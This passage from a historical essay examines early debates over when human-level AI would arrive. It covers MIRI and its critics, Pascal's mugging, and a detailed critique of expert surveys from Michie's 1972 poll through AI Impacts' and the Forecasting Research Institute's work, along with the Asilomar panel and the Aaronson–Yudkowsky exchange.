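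The lists of speed bumps and accelerators come without probabilities, so they show that a forecast should be spread widely, but not where its middle should be. Suppose a forecaster doesn't know even the scale of the problem, and gives equal chances to waits of 10 to 100 years, 100 to 1,000 years and 1,000 to 10,000 years. The probability of a wait longer than a century is then 67%, just within the limit. Adding 10,000 to 100,000 years as a fourth equally likely range raises it to 75%.

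Uncertainty about the date is consistent with the 100-year limit but does not imply it. Muehlhauser also needed evidence that AI was not one of the hardest problems people had ever attempted. Progress in existing programs, cheaper computing and the record of animal evolution all provided some, though reasonable people could disagree about how much. His 70% figure was sensible, but it was harsh to accuse someone who thought 75% of "pretending to know too much".

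### Acting without a date

Muehlhauser and Salamon argued that uncertainty is not a "get out of prediction free" card. People have to decide whether to save for retirement without knowing how long they will live, and saving nothing is also a decision. Similarly, a donor who gives nothing to AI safety acts as if AI is distant, harmless, or impossible to influence with anything the donor could fund.

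The advocates did not need a precise date to decide whether to start work. Muehlhauser wrote that if AI had a good chance of arriving within several decades, people should get to work, but if people could be confident it was thousands of years away, as Aaronson had suggested, they could attend to other things. By that reasoning, either a 20% or a 60% chance of AI this century was enough to justify starting.

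How long preparation takes also matters. Hanson argued in *When Is “Soon”?* that calling an event "soon" is uninformative without some other period to compare it with. A patient with a cancer that will kill in ten years needs to know whether doctors will find a cure in five years or fifty. If the safety problem would take forty years to solve, then AI in thirty years is too soon, and even AI in sixty years would let people delay starting by only twenty. If people could solve it in five years once they saw AI coming, they could wait until then. The advocates had no better estimate of the preparation time than of the date AI would arrive.

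Even a small chance can justify some expense when the stakes are high. A commenter on Sinick's *Can we know what to do about AI?*, a 2013 Less Wrong post, made the comparison with asteroids. Astronomers had spent about $100 million tracking them and, on a generous estimate, had removed a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. At that rate, removing a 9% risk would be worth $9 trillion.

That arithmetic can justify too much. The Singularity Institute's budget in 2009 was $541,080. At the asteroid price, that spending would have been justified if it reduced the risk of extinction by about 1 in 185 million, and nobody can tell whether an organisation has done that. Some supporters argued that even a tiny chance of success made the institute a good investment. Critics called this "Pascal's mugging", after an imaginary mugger who has no weapon but promises an astronomical reward to anyone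 who hands over a wallet. However unlikely the mugger is to pay, a large enough promise makes handing over the wallet look like a good bet.

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, rejected the supporters' argument on these grounds in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* (2012). He added that the institute's most prominent people rejected it too. They claimed a substantial chance of AI this century, and their case also required a substantial chance that their work would help.

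### Could anyone do useful work so early?

Karnofsky summarised the institute's claim as "some chance" of vastly superhuman AI in the next 20 to 100 years. He listed doubts about whether such AI was close enough to matter among several lesser objections, and wrote that he would have found the case strong if those had been his only objections. One of his main objections was that theory written in 2012 would probably have no bearing on the machines people eventually built.

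He expected narrow AI to improve steadily and to change both the world and people's understanding of intelligence long before anyone built a general machine. By then, he thought, researchers would have much better tools for thinking about safety. He compared the institute's work to trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use. He saw an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between "Friendly" and "Unfriendly" goals would end up irrelevant or unimportant, and he thought complex plans usually fail when people cannot test them and learn from the results.

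Shane Legg had a similar doubt, although he expected human-level AI much sooner than most people did and considered it the greatest risk of the century. In his 2011 interview with Kruel, he said that researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level machine would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions, but that abstract analysis would be "very shaky" until they understood such machines in concrete terms.

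Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011) had already argued about this by phone and email. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, put the probability that an AI disaster would kill everyone at 10% or more. He compared humanity to a terminally ill patient who tries whatever might work, even if the time is not ideal, and he compared the institute's work to defusing a bomb. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, was also on the call and distrusted the bomb comparison. He suggested that there might be no bomb, or that it might look quite different from what they imagined, and that the actions they associated with defusing it might set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may be unable to help the bomb squad and should spend their time on other problems.

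Tallinn's comparison is persuasive for a patient who has nothing to lose, but less so if a treatment might make the disease worse or if the same money could buy a better treatment later. Even certainty that AI would arrive by 2100 would not justify research that had no effect on it.

Early research could easily have prepared for the wrong kind of AI, even if it had followed a careful thinker such as Karnofsky. In his emails to Tallinn, he doubted that a program could acquire general intelligence by trial and error, since this seemed to require a perfect simulation of the whole world. He thought people would probably have to understand and formalise general intelligence first. Engineers in the 2020s instead trained their most general systems on enormous collections of text, without that understanding.

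Yudkowsky and colleagues at the institute had conceded in 2010 that it would become easier to learn how to reduce the risks as AI came closer. They therefore recommended early work whose benefits would build up over time. This included mathematical models of programs that modify themselves without changing their goals, better forecasting, studies of how an AI arms race might develop, and international cooperation. Better forecasting methods would be useful even if AI took an unexpected form, which might make a theory of goals fail.

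In *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), Muehlhauser wrote that members of a Friendly AI team would become experts in judging, among other things, which research was likely to stay relevant. They were not supposed to develop one approach blindly and ignore later discoveries. One reader found this unsettling because it sounded like a way to avoid saying anything specific. The response was that pretending to know enough to commit to one approach so early would be worse. The reader then pointed out that the institute had existed for more than a decade.

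The reader had a point. A plan to build up expertise is harder to refute than a particular theory, but donors find it harder to tell whether the plan is working. Yudkowsky agreed in the same discussion that research can come too early. He wrote that a century earlier it would have been really hard to work out what an AI problem looked like, because people had neither computers nor the mathematics of decisions. He thought that by 2012 they had enough of both, but Karnofsky and Legg were much less sure.

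MIRI tried to settle the question with history. In an email exchange, Muehlhauser and Sinick (2013) set out to develop the strongest version of an objection from Aaronson, who had asked how anyone could act on worries about AI while knowing so little about it. Muehlhauser suspected that narrowly aimed work, such as Yudkowsky's mathematics, might be much less reliable so far in advance than broad efforts to improve how people and institutions make decisions.

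MIRI's *How effectively can we plan for future decades?* (2013) reports Jonah Sinick's findings on past attempts to look decades ahead. The most instructive was by Svante Arrhenius, the Swedish scientist who worked out over a century ago how carbon dioxide warms the Earth. Scientists still use his equation, but he badly underestimated how fast people would burn fossil fuels and expected the warming to benefit humanity. Anybody who had acted on his advice would have made the problem worse by burning more coal.

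Sinick judged that the mathematician Norbert Wiener's fears of mass unemployment from automation were naive, and that better reasoning would have improved them even at the time. A more encouraging story, which Sinick could not find a way to check, was about a think tank that the Ford Foundation had set up in India. It seemed to achieve nothing for ten years, but then people it had influenced helped lead India out of its 1991 economic crisis. With so few cases, MIRI drew no confident conclusion about whether people can plan decades ahead.

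Open Philanthropy later reviewed the theoretical research itself. It judged that MIRI had made fairly limited progress on its main programme, which studied the mathematics of idealised reasoning machines, and that the programme had little potential to reduce the risks compared with other research it might fund. It decided against a grant of $1.5 million a year for two years. Karnofsky was by then running Open Philanthropy, so this was not a new, independent opinion. Open Philanthropy also called its view of the programme's potential especially tentative, because some of its advisers thought such research could have significant value. Still, the review counts against the most narrowly aimed of MIRI's early work. It has much less bearing on the decision to start preparing, because Open Philanthropy wanted to fund other AI safety research and so had already accepted the case for preparing.

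## What did surveys of experts show, and who answered them?

Muehlhauser and Salamon's coin model leaves out what AI programs can do. AI researchers know more about that than anyone else, so it makes sense to ask them when they expect human-level AI. People ran at least seven such surveys between 1972 and 2013. The results are hard to use because several organisers looked for respondents at conferences on human-level AI, where many people expect it soon.

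### The early surveys

Donald Michie, a British AI researcher, polled 67 computer scientists in 1972. In 2006 Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference for the fiftieth anniversary of its original AI workshop, where the audience used wireless devices to vote on the future of the field. Three years later Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and a colleague handed out a questionnaire at Goertzel's AGI conference, and in 2011 Sandberg and Bostrom did the same at a conference on machine intelligence in Oxford. Kruel sent his questions by email. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported the largest survey of the period, for which about 550 people were invited in 2012 and 2013.

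Where the last column of the table gives three years separated by strokes, they are the medians for a 10%, 50% and 90% chance.

| Survey | Who answered | Response rate | What they had to date | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michie, 1972 (published 1973) | British and American computer scientists in or near machine intelligence; 67 polled | Unknown | Computers with intelligence "at adult human level" | Median answer 50 years; commonest answer more than 50 |
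| AI@50, 2006 | 123 voters at the Dartmouth anniversary | Unknown | Machines that simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence" | 19% within 50 years, 41% later, 41% never |
| Baum and colleagues, 2009 | 21 people at an AGI conference | Unknown | Three tests: an exam for nine-year-olds, the Turing test, Nobel-level research | 50% chance by 2030, 2040 and 2045 respectively |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | 35 people at a machine intelligence conference | 41% | "Human-level machine intelligence" | 2028 / 2050 / 2150 |
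| Kruel, 2011–2013 | 19 people who gave all three years | Unknown | AI roughly as good as humans at science, mathematics, engineering and programming | 2025 / 2035 / 2070 |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | 170 answers from four groups | 31% | A machine that can do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human" | 2022 / 2040 / 2075 |

Most of the computer scientists Michie surveyed expected human-level AI by 2022 at the latest, which was too early. Michie's graph, as Müller and Bostrom reproduce it, has 1 answer at ten years, 17 at twenty, 19 at fifty and 25 beyond fifty. The graph's heading calls these percentages, but they add up to only 62, so they may be numbers of people, with five of the 67 leaving the question blank. Either way, 37 out of every 62 answers were for fifty years or less. MIRI was therefore generous in thinking that Michie's respondents, a more representative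 group than the others, had done pretty well because their most common answer was more than 50 years.

Sandberg and Bostrom calculated their medians from 30 of the 35 respondents, leaving out the five who doubted that human-level AI would ever arrive.

Kruel chose whom to write to, so his interviewees are not a sample of any particular population. AI Impacts' *Kruel AI Interviews* counts 37 interviewees and 20 full answers instead of 19, but reports the same medians. Of the 27 whose answers were detailed enough for a MIRI dataset, AI Impacts classed ten as AGI researchers, thirteen as other AI researchers, one as a futurist and three as none of these.

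### Who goes to a conference on human-level AI?

Few people spend their own time and travel money on a problem they expect to remain hopeless for a century. Suppose a field has 1,000 researchers, of whom 100 expect human-level AI by 2040 and 900 expect it later or never. If 20% of the first group and 1% of the second attend a conference on the subject, the audience will be 20 people who expect it by 2040 and 9 who don't. More than two-thirds of the experts surveyed there would expect human-level AI by 2040, compared with only a tenth of the whole field.

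Muehlhauser acknowledged in his 2013 essay for MIRI that most of the surveys were not very helpful because they suffered from strong sampling bias. He thought Kruel's interviewees were also disproportionately enthusiasts.

People enthusiastic about technology in general do not always give early dates, though. One of the surveys Muehlhauser criticised, published by William Bainbridge in 2005, went to participants at three conferences on combining nanotechnology, biotechnology, computing and cognitive science. Their median year for having the computing power and knowledge to build the functional equivalent of a human brain was 2085, forty years later than the AGI conference's median for Nobel-level research. Perhaps the dates depend on whether people have staked their careers on AGI in particular.

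### Müller and Bostrom's four groups

Müller and Bostrom sent the same questions to four groups, which let them compare enthusiasts with other experts. People at a 2011 conference in Thessaloniki on the philosophy and theory of AI mostly did no technical work and were often sceptical of claims that progress would be easy. People at two conferences on AGI, held together in Oxford in December 2012, mostly did technical work and believed that the field should return to general intelligence. The third group was members of the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which accepts only published researchers. The fourth was the 100 most cited living authors in AI, who were older than most academics and often American.

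| Group | Answers | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy of AI conference | 43 of 88 (49%) | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| AGI conferences | 72 of 111 (65%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 (10%) | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most cited authors | 29 of 100 (29%) | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| Combined | 170 of 549 (31%) | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

The combined median of 2040 is the AGI group's own median, and it is eight to ten years earlier than that of any other group. The AGI group had the highest response rate and supplied 42% of the answers. Müller had organised the philosophy conference, and he and Bostrom had organised or hosted the AGI ones, so two-thirds of the answers came from people who had attended their events. Müller and Bostrom's summary gives the date for even odds as "around 2040-2050", which describes the four groups better than 2040 does. (AI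 Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* lists 2022, 2040 and 2075 for the most cited authors, but those are the combined figures.)

Ten years is a small gap. If the AGI group's views had been far from those of the rest of the field, the most cited authors should have given dates much later than 2050, and those who answered did not. Their date for a 90% probability was 2070, slightly earlier than the combined group's.

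The groups disagreed more about methods. When Müller and Bostrom asked which research approaches might contribute most, 46% of the AGI group chose whole brain emulation, but none of the most cited authors did. Across all four groups, cognitive science was the most popular choice at 48%, ahead of neural networks at 40% and large datasets at 36%.

The medians also understate scepticism, because Müller and Bostrom left out respondents who ticked "never" instead of choosing a year. Only seven people ticked it for a 50% chance, but 28 did for a 90% chance. Counting those 28 as later than any date would move the median for a 90% chance to about the 60th percentile of the years chosen, somewhere after 2075.

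### What can 29 answers out of 100 show?

Of the hundred most cited authors, 29 replied, and about 15 of them gave at least even odds of human-level AI by 2050. The share of the full hundred who held that view could be anywhere from about 15%, if the other 71 would all have named a later year, to about 86%, if they would all have named 2050 or earlier. Any narrower estimate depends on a guess about why those 71 didn't answer.

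One reason for not responding was contempt for the question. Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research for forty years and had given a keynote speech at the Thessaloniki conference, told Müller and Bostrom, "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He considered any discussion of imminent superintelligence misguided. If many people didn't respond for the same reason, the published median dates are too early. Others may have been too busy to respond, whatever their opinion.

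Müller and Bostrom checked whether the experts who had not answered expected later dates. They picked 28 of them at random, 11 from the philosophy conference and 17 from the most cited authors, and urged them by personal email to respond. Three did. The one from the philosophy conference gave a date for even odds of human-level AI that was decades later than that group's median. The two highly cited authors gave dates averaging 2025, a quarter of a century earlier than their group's median. Müller and Bostrom found no support for the worry that non-respondents expected later dates, but acknowledged that the sample was too small for a confident judgement. A larger sample would also not fix the problem that anyone who objected to the survey as strongly as Dreyfus would have been among the 25 who refused again.

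Müller and Bostrom concluded that the results revealed a view "among experts" that AI would probably reach human ability by 2040 to 2050. They advised readers to treat this with some caution, and said they had aimed to measure opinion rather than produce a well-founded forecast. The data support only the narrower claim that about half of the experts who answered gave even odds of this happening by then.

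### How the wording moves the date

At AI@50, 41% of voters said machines would never simulate "learning and every other aspect of human intelligence". Muehlhauser suspected that some of them took "every aspect" to include consciousness, which many people think no machine can have. He also noted that many of the voters were students.

Another question from the same day suggests that he was right about the wording. It asked when people would understand the basic operations of the brain well enough to create a machine simulation of human thought. This time 49% said within 50 years, compared with 19% on the first question, and the share who said never fell to 21%. People would presumably have to understand thought before they could simulate it, so somewhat earlier dates make sense. That does not explain why half as many chose never. (Fewer people voted on the second question, 89 instead of 123,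 so part of the change may come from who pressed a button.)

Müller and Bostrom avoided the terms "human-level", "artificial general intelligence" and "singularity" because they thought these would either provoke resistance or associate the survey with one camp. Instead they coined the term "high-level machine intelligence" and defined it by the jobs it could do. They later wished they had said whether "most professions" meant most kinds of job or the jobs that most people do, and one expert wrote back that it was unclear what a typical human is. A typical human cannot perform surgery or fly an aircraft, so a machine could match one in many professions without being able to do the work. Most respondents probably imagined a typical surgeon and a typical pilot, which is a far harder standard.

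Kruel's median estimate, 2035, was five years earlier than Müller and Bostrom's and fifteen years earlier than Sandberg and Bostrom's. His definition may help explain the difference. It covered science, mathematics, engineering and programming, and allowed the machine to be better at some of these than others. A program could meet it without being able to repair a pipe or calm a patient. But several of his respondents were AGI researchers, so nobody can separate the effect of his wording from the effect of whom he asked.

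### A poll of AAAI fellows

Oren Etzioni, who ran Paul Allen's AI institute, objected to Bostrom's use of such surveys. In 2016 he put one question to the leading researchers who had been named fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). He quoted Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when people would achieve it. Eighty of the 193 fellows replied. None said within ten years, 7.5% said in ten to 25 years, 67.5% said in more than 25 years, and 25% said never. Etzioni added the last two figures and concluded that for 92.5% of the respondents superintelligence was beyond the foreseeable horizon. MIT Technology Review published the result under the headline "No, the Experts Don't Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity".

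Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied in the same magazine that the headline did not follow from Etzioni's survey. Etzioni had asked when researchers expected superintelligence, and a researcher can expect it in forty years and still be worried about it now.

Etzioni's numbers also fit Müller and Bostrom's quite well. The most cited authors who answered Müller and Bostrom's survey gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2050, and a 50% chance that a machine greatly surpassing every human in most professions would follow within 30 years. Someone with those views would expect superintelligence around 2080, and would have answered "more than 25 years" to Etzioni's question in 2016. That category is wide enough to include both 2045 and 3000.

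His poll is still useful evidence of scepticism. The fellows were a distinguished group, and a quarter of those who responded said never. The response rate was 41%, compared with 29% among the most cited authors Müller and Bostrom surveyed.

### Thousands of published researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts addressed the sampling problem more systematically. In 2016 she and her colleagues wrote to everyone they could reach who had recently published at NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, whether or not they had shown an interest in general AI. They repeated the survey in 2022 and extended it to six publication venues in 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, compares the results.

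The surveys asked for the date of human-level AI in two ways. Some respondents estimated when unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when machines could perform every occupation better and more cheaply. Both questions were about when this would be feasible, even if nobody chose to do it.

| Survey | Respondents | Response rate | Even odds, all tasks | Even odds, all occupations |
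|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |

The last two columns ought to be nearly the same, because an occupation is made up of tasks, and a machine that does every task better than people can also do every occupation better. Yet the answers are between 69 and 104 years apart. Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that people who got the occupations question first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated, then tried to think of a job that would be among the last. Thinking about the hardest jobs to automate probably led them to give a later date for all occupations. Also, only the tasks question told respondents to assume that no major disruption would hold science back.

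A smaller change in the question also affected the answers. Half the respondents named the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of a milestone being reached. The others received fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years, and gave a probability for each. In 2023, respondents who named years gave the all-tasks milestone a 50% chance by 2040, while those who gave probabilities reached 50% in 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two groups. Kruel, Sandberg and Bostrom, and Müller and Bostrom had all asked for years, the form that produces earlier dates.

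To get the dates in the table, Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. The dates are therefore not ordinary medians. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) notes that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement, so a different analyst could get a different year from the same answers.

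People often match survey dates with the wrong definitions. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, attaches the "most human professions" definition to Grace's results. That wording came from Müller and Bostrom, and Grace asked about a far stricter standard. The stricter standard may account for much of the difference between 2050, the date from the most cited authors in Müller and Bostrom's survey, and 2061, the date from Grace's first survey.

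### Did the right people answer, and had they thought about it?

About 85% of the researchers Grace contacted in 2023 did not take part, so Dreyfus's objection could also apply to her surveys. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, read the questions that year and declined to answer. He thought many of them were written from the point of view of people who fear human extinction, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

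AI Impacts' *FAQ* gives reasons to think such refusals had little effect. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", AI Impacts paid people to take part, and 95% of those who answered one question finished the survey. Only about 15% of people who looked at the questions left without answering any. The clearest bias AI Impacts found would make the published dates too late, because researchers with a first degree from Asia were less likely to respond than others, and those who did respond expected human-level AI sooner.

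This is a much better sample than a conference audience, but it has a weakness those audiences lacked: only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought extensively about when machines would become smarter than people. Believers in imminent AI are therefore unlikely to have dominated the results, but most respondents were experts on something else, such as image recognition or robot arms, and may have made up a date on the spot. The writer Scott Alexander thinks they did, and in *Through a Glass Darkly* he cites the gap between their answers about tasks and about occupations as a sign of it.

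Alexander found more evidence in the 2022 survey, which covered 32 specific milestones, some of which programs had already reached. Respondents predicted that it would take until 2027 for a program to play poker well enough to win the World Series of Poker, although Alexander's judges agreed that one had reached this standard in 2019. They expected five other milestones to take between four and ten years, but ChatGPT reached all five about three months after the survey closed. Alexander also found that the typical predicted date had moved three years later in the six years between surveys. Respondents seem to have partly chosen a number of years that sounded reasonable for a hard problem, regardless of when they were asked.

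The arrival of ChatGPT led researchers to expect human-level AI sooner. Between 2016 and 2022, the forecast date for all tasks moved only one year earlier. Between 2022 and 2023, it moved 13 years earlier, and the date for all occupations moved 48 years earlier. The wider sample does not explain the change, because researchers who had published at the original two conferences gave much the same answers in 2023 as those from the four new venues.

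### After 2023

AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024. It wrote in October 2025 that results were coming soon, but its blog still listed none in May 2026.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, surveys a standing panel of AI scientists, people from industry, economists and policy researchers. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026. The survey defined AGI as a system that outperforms nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour.

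The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming that happened, the median forecasts were a 25% chance by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying these by the 80% gives an overall chance of roughly 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. "Superforecasters", people with excellent records at predicting world events, gave the same 80% chance and, on the same assumption, a 50% chance by 2047.

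The question was about what the panel would one day say, which may differ from what will be true. A critic in the discussion of *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the panel, complained that the institute had reported an earlier answer of this kind as the probability of the outcome itself, and the institute corrected its wording.

Survey results still depend heavily on who answers. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a group of forecasters, many of them junior AI professionals with views common among people who work on AI safety. Half expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and 90% expected it by 2040.

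### Could the advocates say that many experts agreed with them?

Around 2010, early AI safety advocates had little basis for saying that many experts expected human-level AI by 2050. The 21 people at Goertzel's conference expected it, but in the broadest recent vote, at Dartmouth, fewer than a fifth thought machines would match every aspect of human intelligence by 2056. By 2013 the claim was fair if "many" meant many of those who answered. Of the hundred most cited authors in AI, 29 answered, and about 15 of them gave even odds by 2050. They had no connection with the advocates that would explain their answers. Saying "most experts" would still have been an overstatement, because nobody knew what the 71 who didn't answer thought, and the date from Grace's broader sample three years later was 2061.

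The claim about 2100 is better supported, but the support depends on how the question is worded. Respondents to Grace's 2016 survey gave a 50% chance that machines could do all tasks by 2061 and all occupations by 2136. An advocate who said that most AI researchers expected human-level AI by 2100 could have cited the first date, and a critic could have replied with the second.

Muehlhauser and Salamon claimed only that human-level AI had a significant probability of arriving this century, and the surveys solidly support that claim. In every group that Müller and Bostrom questioned, the median respondent saw a 10% chance by 2024 or earlier. The latest date in Grace's 2023 survey was 2116, for the automation of all occupations, but respondents still gave that a 10% chance by 2037. Some researchers put the probability before 2100 close to zero, and some of them refused to fill in questionnaires,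 but among the people who answered, those with this view were a minority.

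## Why did most AI researchers disagree?

In surveys, AI researchers said when they expected human-level AI, but they were seldom asked for their reasons. A 2009 panel of leading members of AAAI, the society whose fellows Etzioni later polled, came closest to an official answer. The panelists doubted that an intelligence explosion or a Singularity was coming. They did not say when they expected human-level AI, and some researchers who shared their doubts about an explosion thought human-level AI would probably arrive this century.

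### The Asilomar panel

Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher who was then AAAI's president, started the panel in 2008 to consider how advances in AI might affect society. AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, including Horvitz and his co-chair, Bart Selman of Cornell University. The other members included Etzioni; Tom Mitchell, who wrote a standard textbook on machine learning; Andrew Ng of Stanford; and Sebastian Thrun, whose driverless car Stanley won a desert race in 2005. Nobody from the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute was on the list.

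The members split into three groups, which looked at the pace and control of AI, at nearer-term problems such as privacy and criminal misuse, and at ethics and law. They talked by email and phone for several months. In February 2009, 19 of them met for two days at Asilomar, on the Californian coast, where molecular biologists had met in 1975 to discuss the risks of recombinant DNA. In their interim report, *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures*, Horvitz and Selman (2009) played down the parallel. The biologists had recently learned to modify genes and needed answers urgently, whereas AI had advanced gradually, at a pace its own researchers openly called "somewhat disappointing".

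Horvitz and Selman reported "overall skepticism" about an intelligence explosion, a "coming singularity", and people losing control of intelligent systems on a large scale. The group that had studied these questions suggested telling the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explaining why scientists felt comfortable, and drawing attention to problems people could act on sooner. The panel still wanted more research on how to understand and verify what complex programs might do. Some members also wanted a better definition of "intelligence explosion" to help researchers judge how likely one was.

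The interim report gives no date or probability for human-level AI. Someone who expected it in 2060, and thought it would then improve slowly and stay under control, could have agreed with the panel completely. The report also contains very little argument. Horvitz and Selman associated the hopes with Kurzweil and the fears with popular novels and films, although the panel's members had also reviewed earlier writing on the intelligence explosion. The remark about disappointing progress was the closest they came to evidence about timing. They did not say whether anyone on the panel dissented.

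Someone on Less Wrong who came across the report late complained of finding no justification for the panel's position. The complaint was fair, since the panel itself had advised sharing the rationale with the public.

Robin Hanson then asked Yudkowsky why he was so sure that he knew better. Hanson argued that world-class AI experts almost certainly knew something relevant that Yudkowsky did not, and that their disagreement should worry him even if they had never read his work. Yudkowsky answered that most of them had no idea he existed, and that until he saw their analysis, he would assume they had made a snap judgement, as Lord Kelvin had when he dismissed flying machines while the Wright brothers were using "actual math". He thought "Show me your reasons" was a reasonable request. Hanson pointed out that Yudkowsky's own reasons were spread over many blog posts, that he had not sent a compact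 version to standard journals, and that he had not asked any of the panel's members for their reasons.

An expert's unexplained opinion is still evidence, as Hanson said, but its strength depends on how much the expert knows about the question. The panel published its opinion of the intelligence explosion but no dates. Its members knew better than almost anyone what programs could do in 2009 and how quickly they were improving, so their dates would have been valuable. Like everyone else, they had no comparable experience of machines that redesign themselves, so their published opinion was weaker evidence.

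### Aaronson's few thousand years

Scott Aaronson did publish his reasons. He studied the theory of quantum computing, but had worked on AI as a student, including a spell programming robots to play football. Aaronson (2008), in *The Singularity Is Far*, replied to Kurzweil's book. He accepted that machines cleverer than people were compatible with the laws of physics, and said he would welcome them if they showed originality, humour and wit. He doubted that they were near, even if "near" meant before 2300. He gave five reasons for not spending his life on the subject:

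1. Researchers could not yet answer far easier questions that they would probably have to settle first. Mathematicians are used to this. They can state a problem perfectly clearly and have no idea how far away the solution is.
2. The more distant a goal is, the more likely people are to discover on the way that it was the wrong goal.
3. A few people were already thinking about the Singularity and saying what was worth saying, so he could do more good elsewhere.
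4. The doomsday argument warns against assuming that humanity is at the start of a very long history. If civilisations usually grow until they exhaust their planets, most people who ever live will find themselves close to the end.
5. His own experience of AI research suggested an exciting field with a very long way to go. If forced to guess, he would say human-level AI needed "many more centuries or millennia" of work.

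The third reason is about how Aaronson should spend his time, and the doomsday argument is about whether civilisation will last, so neither is a reason to think AI is harder to build. His case for a late date therefore rests mostly on the unanswered questions and on his impression of the field. These are somewhat inconsistent, because nobody can know that the solution is centuries away if nobody can tell how far away it is.

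In the comments, Yudkowsky objected that Aaronson was "confusing [his] ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". He argued that physicists can be confident there is no clever shortcut to making a star out of hydrogen because they know what it takes, but nobody understood intelligence well enough to say the same about AI. He added that heavier-than-air flight still looked fifty years away or impossible when it was five years away.

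Michael Vassar, who soon afterwards became the Singularity Institute's president, questioned the word "millennia". He could think of only a few goals that people had reached through centuries of steady progress, and essentially none that had taken millennia.

Aaronson and Yudkowsky discussed the disagreement again in a recorded conversation in 2009, where, according to MIRI's transcript, Aaronson explained his estimate of "a few thousand years". He started with how far AI researchers had come in fifty years. In the 1960s, according to a famous story, someone had treated computer vision as a summer project for an undergraduate. Researchers had since learned, he said, that they were competing with a billion years of evolution. He did not mean the figure precisely, and said the true answer might be hundreds of years or tens of thousands.

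Yudkowsky asked whether Aaronson really thought that science had four to six times as far to go as it had come since Galileo. Aaronson said yes. Yudkowsky replied that people had been building serious computers for only about 65 years, so it seemed odd to conclude that AI needed a hundred times as much work again. He also tried taking Aaronson's uncertainty literally, arguing that someone who has no idea even of the scale of a wait should expect it to last about as long again as it already has. In 2009, that meant another fifty or sixty years. Laplace's rule gives almost the same answer. After 53 years of failure since the Dartmouth workshop, it gives a 50% chance of success within the next 54 years. Yudkowsky acknowledged that his method has an absurd consequence. If AI took another fifty years, then two days before it arrived, a forecaster using the method would still predict a wait of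 a hundred years.

Aaronson replied that he was not completely ignorant about the scale, because what he knew of AI made waits of thousands of years seem likely. Yudkowsky then suggested that AI felt extremely hard to Aaronson, so when asked for a number of years, he chose one that sounded equally impressive rather than making a real estimate. Aaronson said he thought this was "basically correct."

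That is a large concession, but it does little to support Yudkowsky's own forecast, because he hadn't derived "one to ten decades" either. Aaronson could also name something that would change his mind. If a few people in a basement could produce a superintelligence by working out the right mathematics, he had no intuition that ruled it out within twenty years. But he doubted that technology developed that way. He thought most of it came from large international efforts, and he expected to see machines as clever as ants, then frogs, before anyone built one as clever as a person.

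*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) argues that prominent debates about the future of AI are mostly philosophical disagreements about how technology changes, and only secondarily disagreements about the machines. The conversation between Aaronson and Yudkowsky fits this description well. They accepted the same physics and roughly the same history of AI research, but disagreed about what usually happens between a hard problem and its solution.

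When readers of his blog mocked Yudkowsky, Aaronson answered in *My diavlog with Eliezer Yudkowsky* that the questions were important. He said that anyone who believed the Singularity was near, and that people had a real chance of influencing how it turned out, would be sensible to become obsessed with it.

### Could anyone forecast something so poorly understood?

The engineers' magazine IEEE Spectrum devoted its June 2008 issue to the Singularity and invited several sceptics to contribute. The introduction, *Waiting for the Rapture*, accepts that a machine could in principle reproduce everything a brain does, and describes this as a matter of time. The editor, himself a sceptic, objected to the schedule. A computer that became conscious in 400 years would be no use to people who hoped to upload their minds before they died, and he suspected that this hope explained why the predicted dates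 were so conveniently close.

The science journalist John Horgan collected the views of neuroscientists for the issue. The neuroscientists did not know how a brain produces a conscious mind, how it stores memories, or even which features of a neuron's firing carry information. These gaps in knowledge are a strong objection to the idea of uploading anyone by 2030, but they matter less for a machine that only has to behave intelligently.

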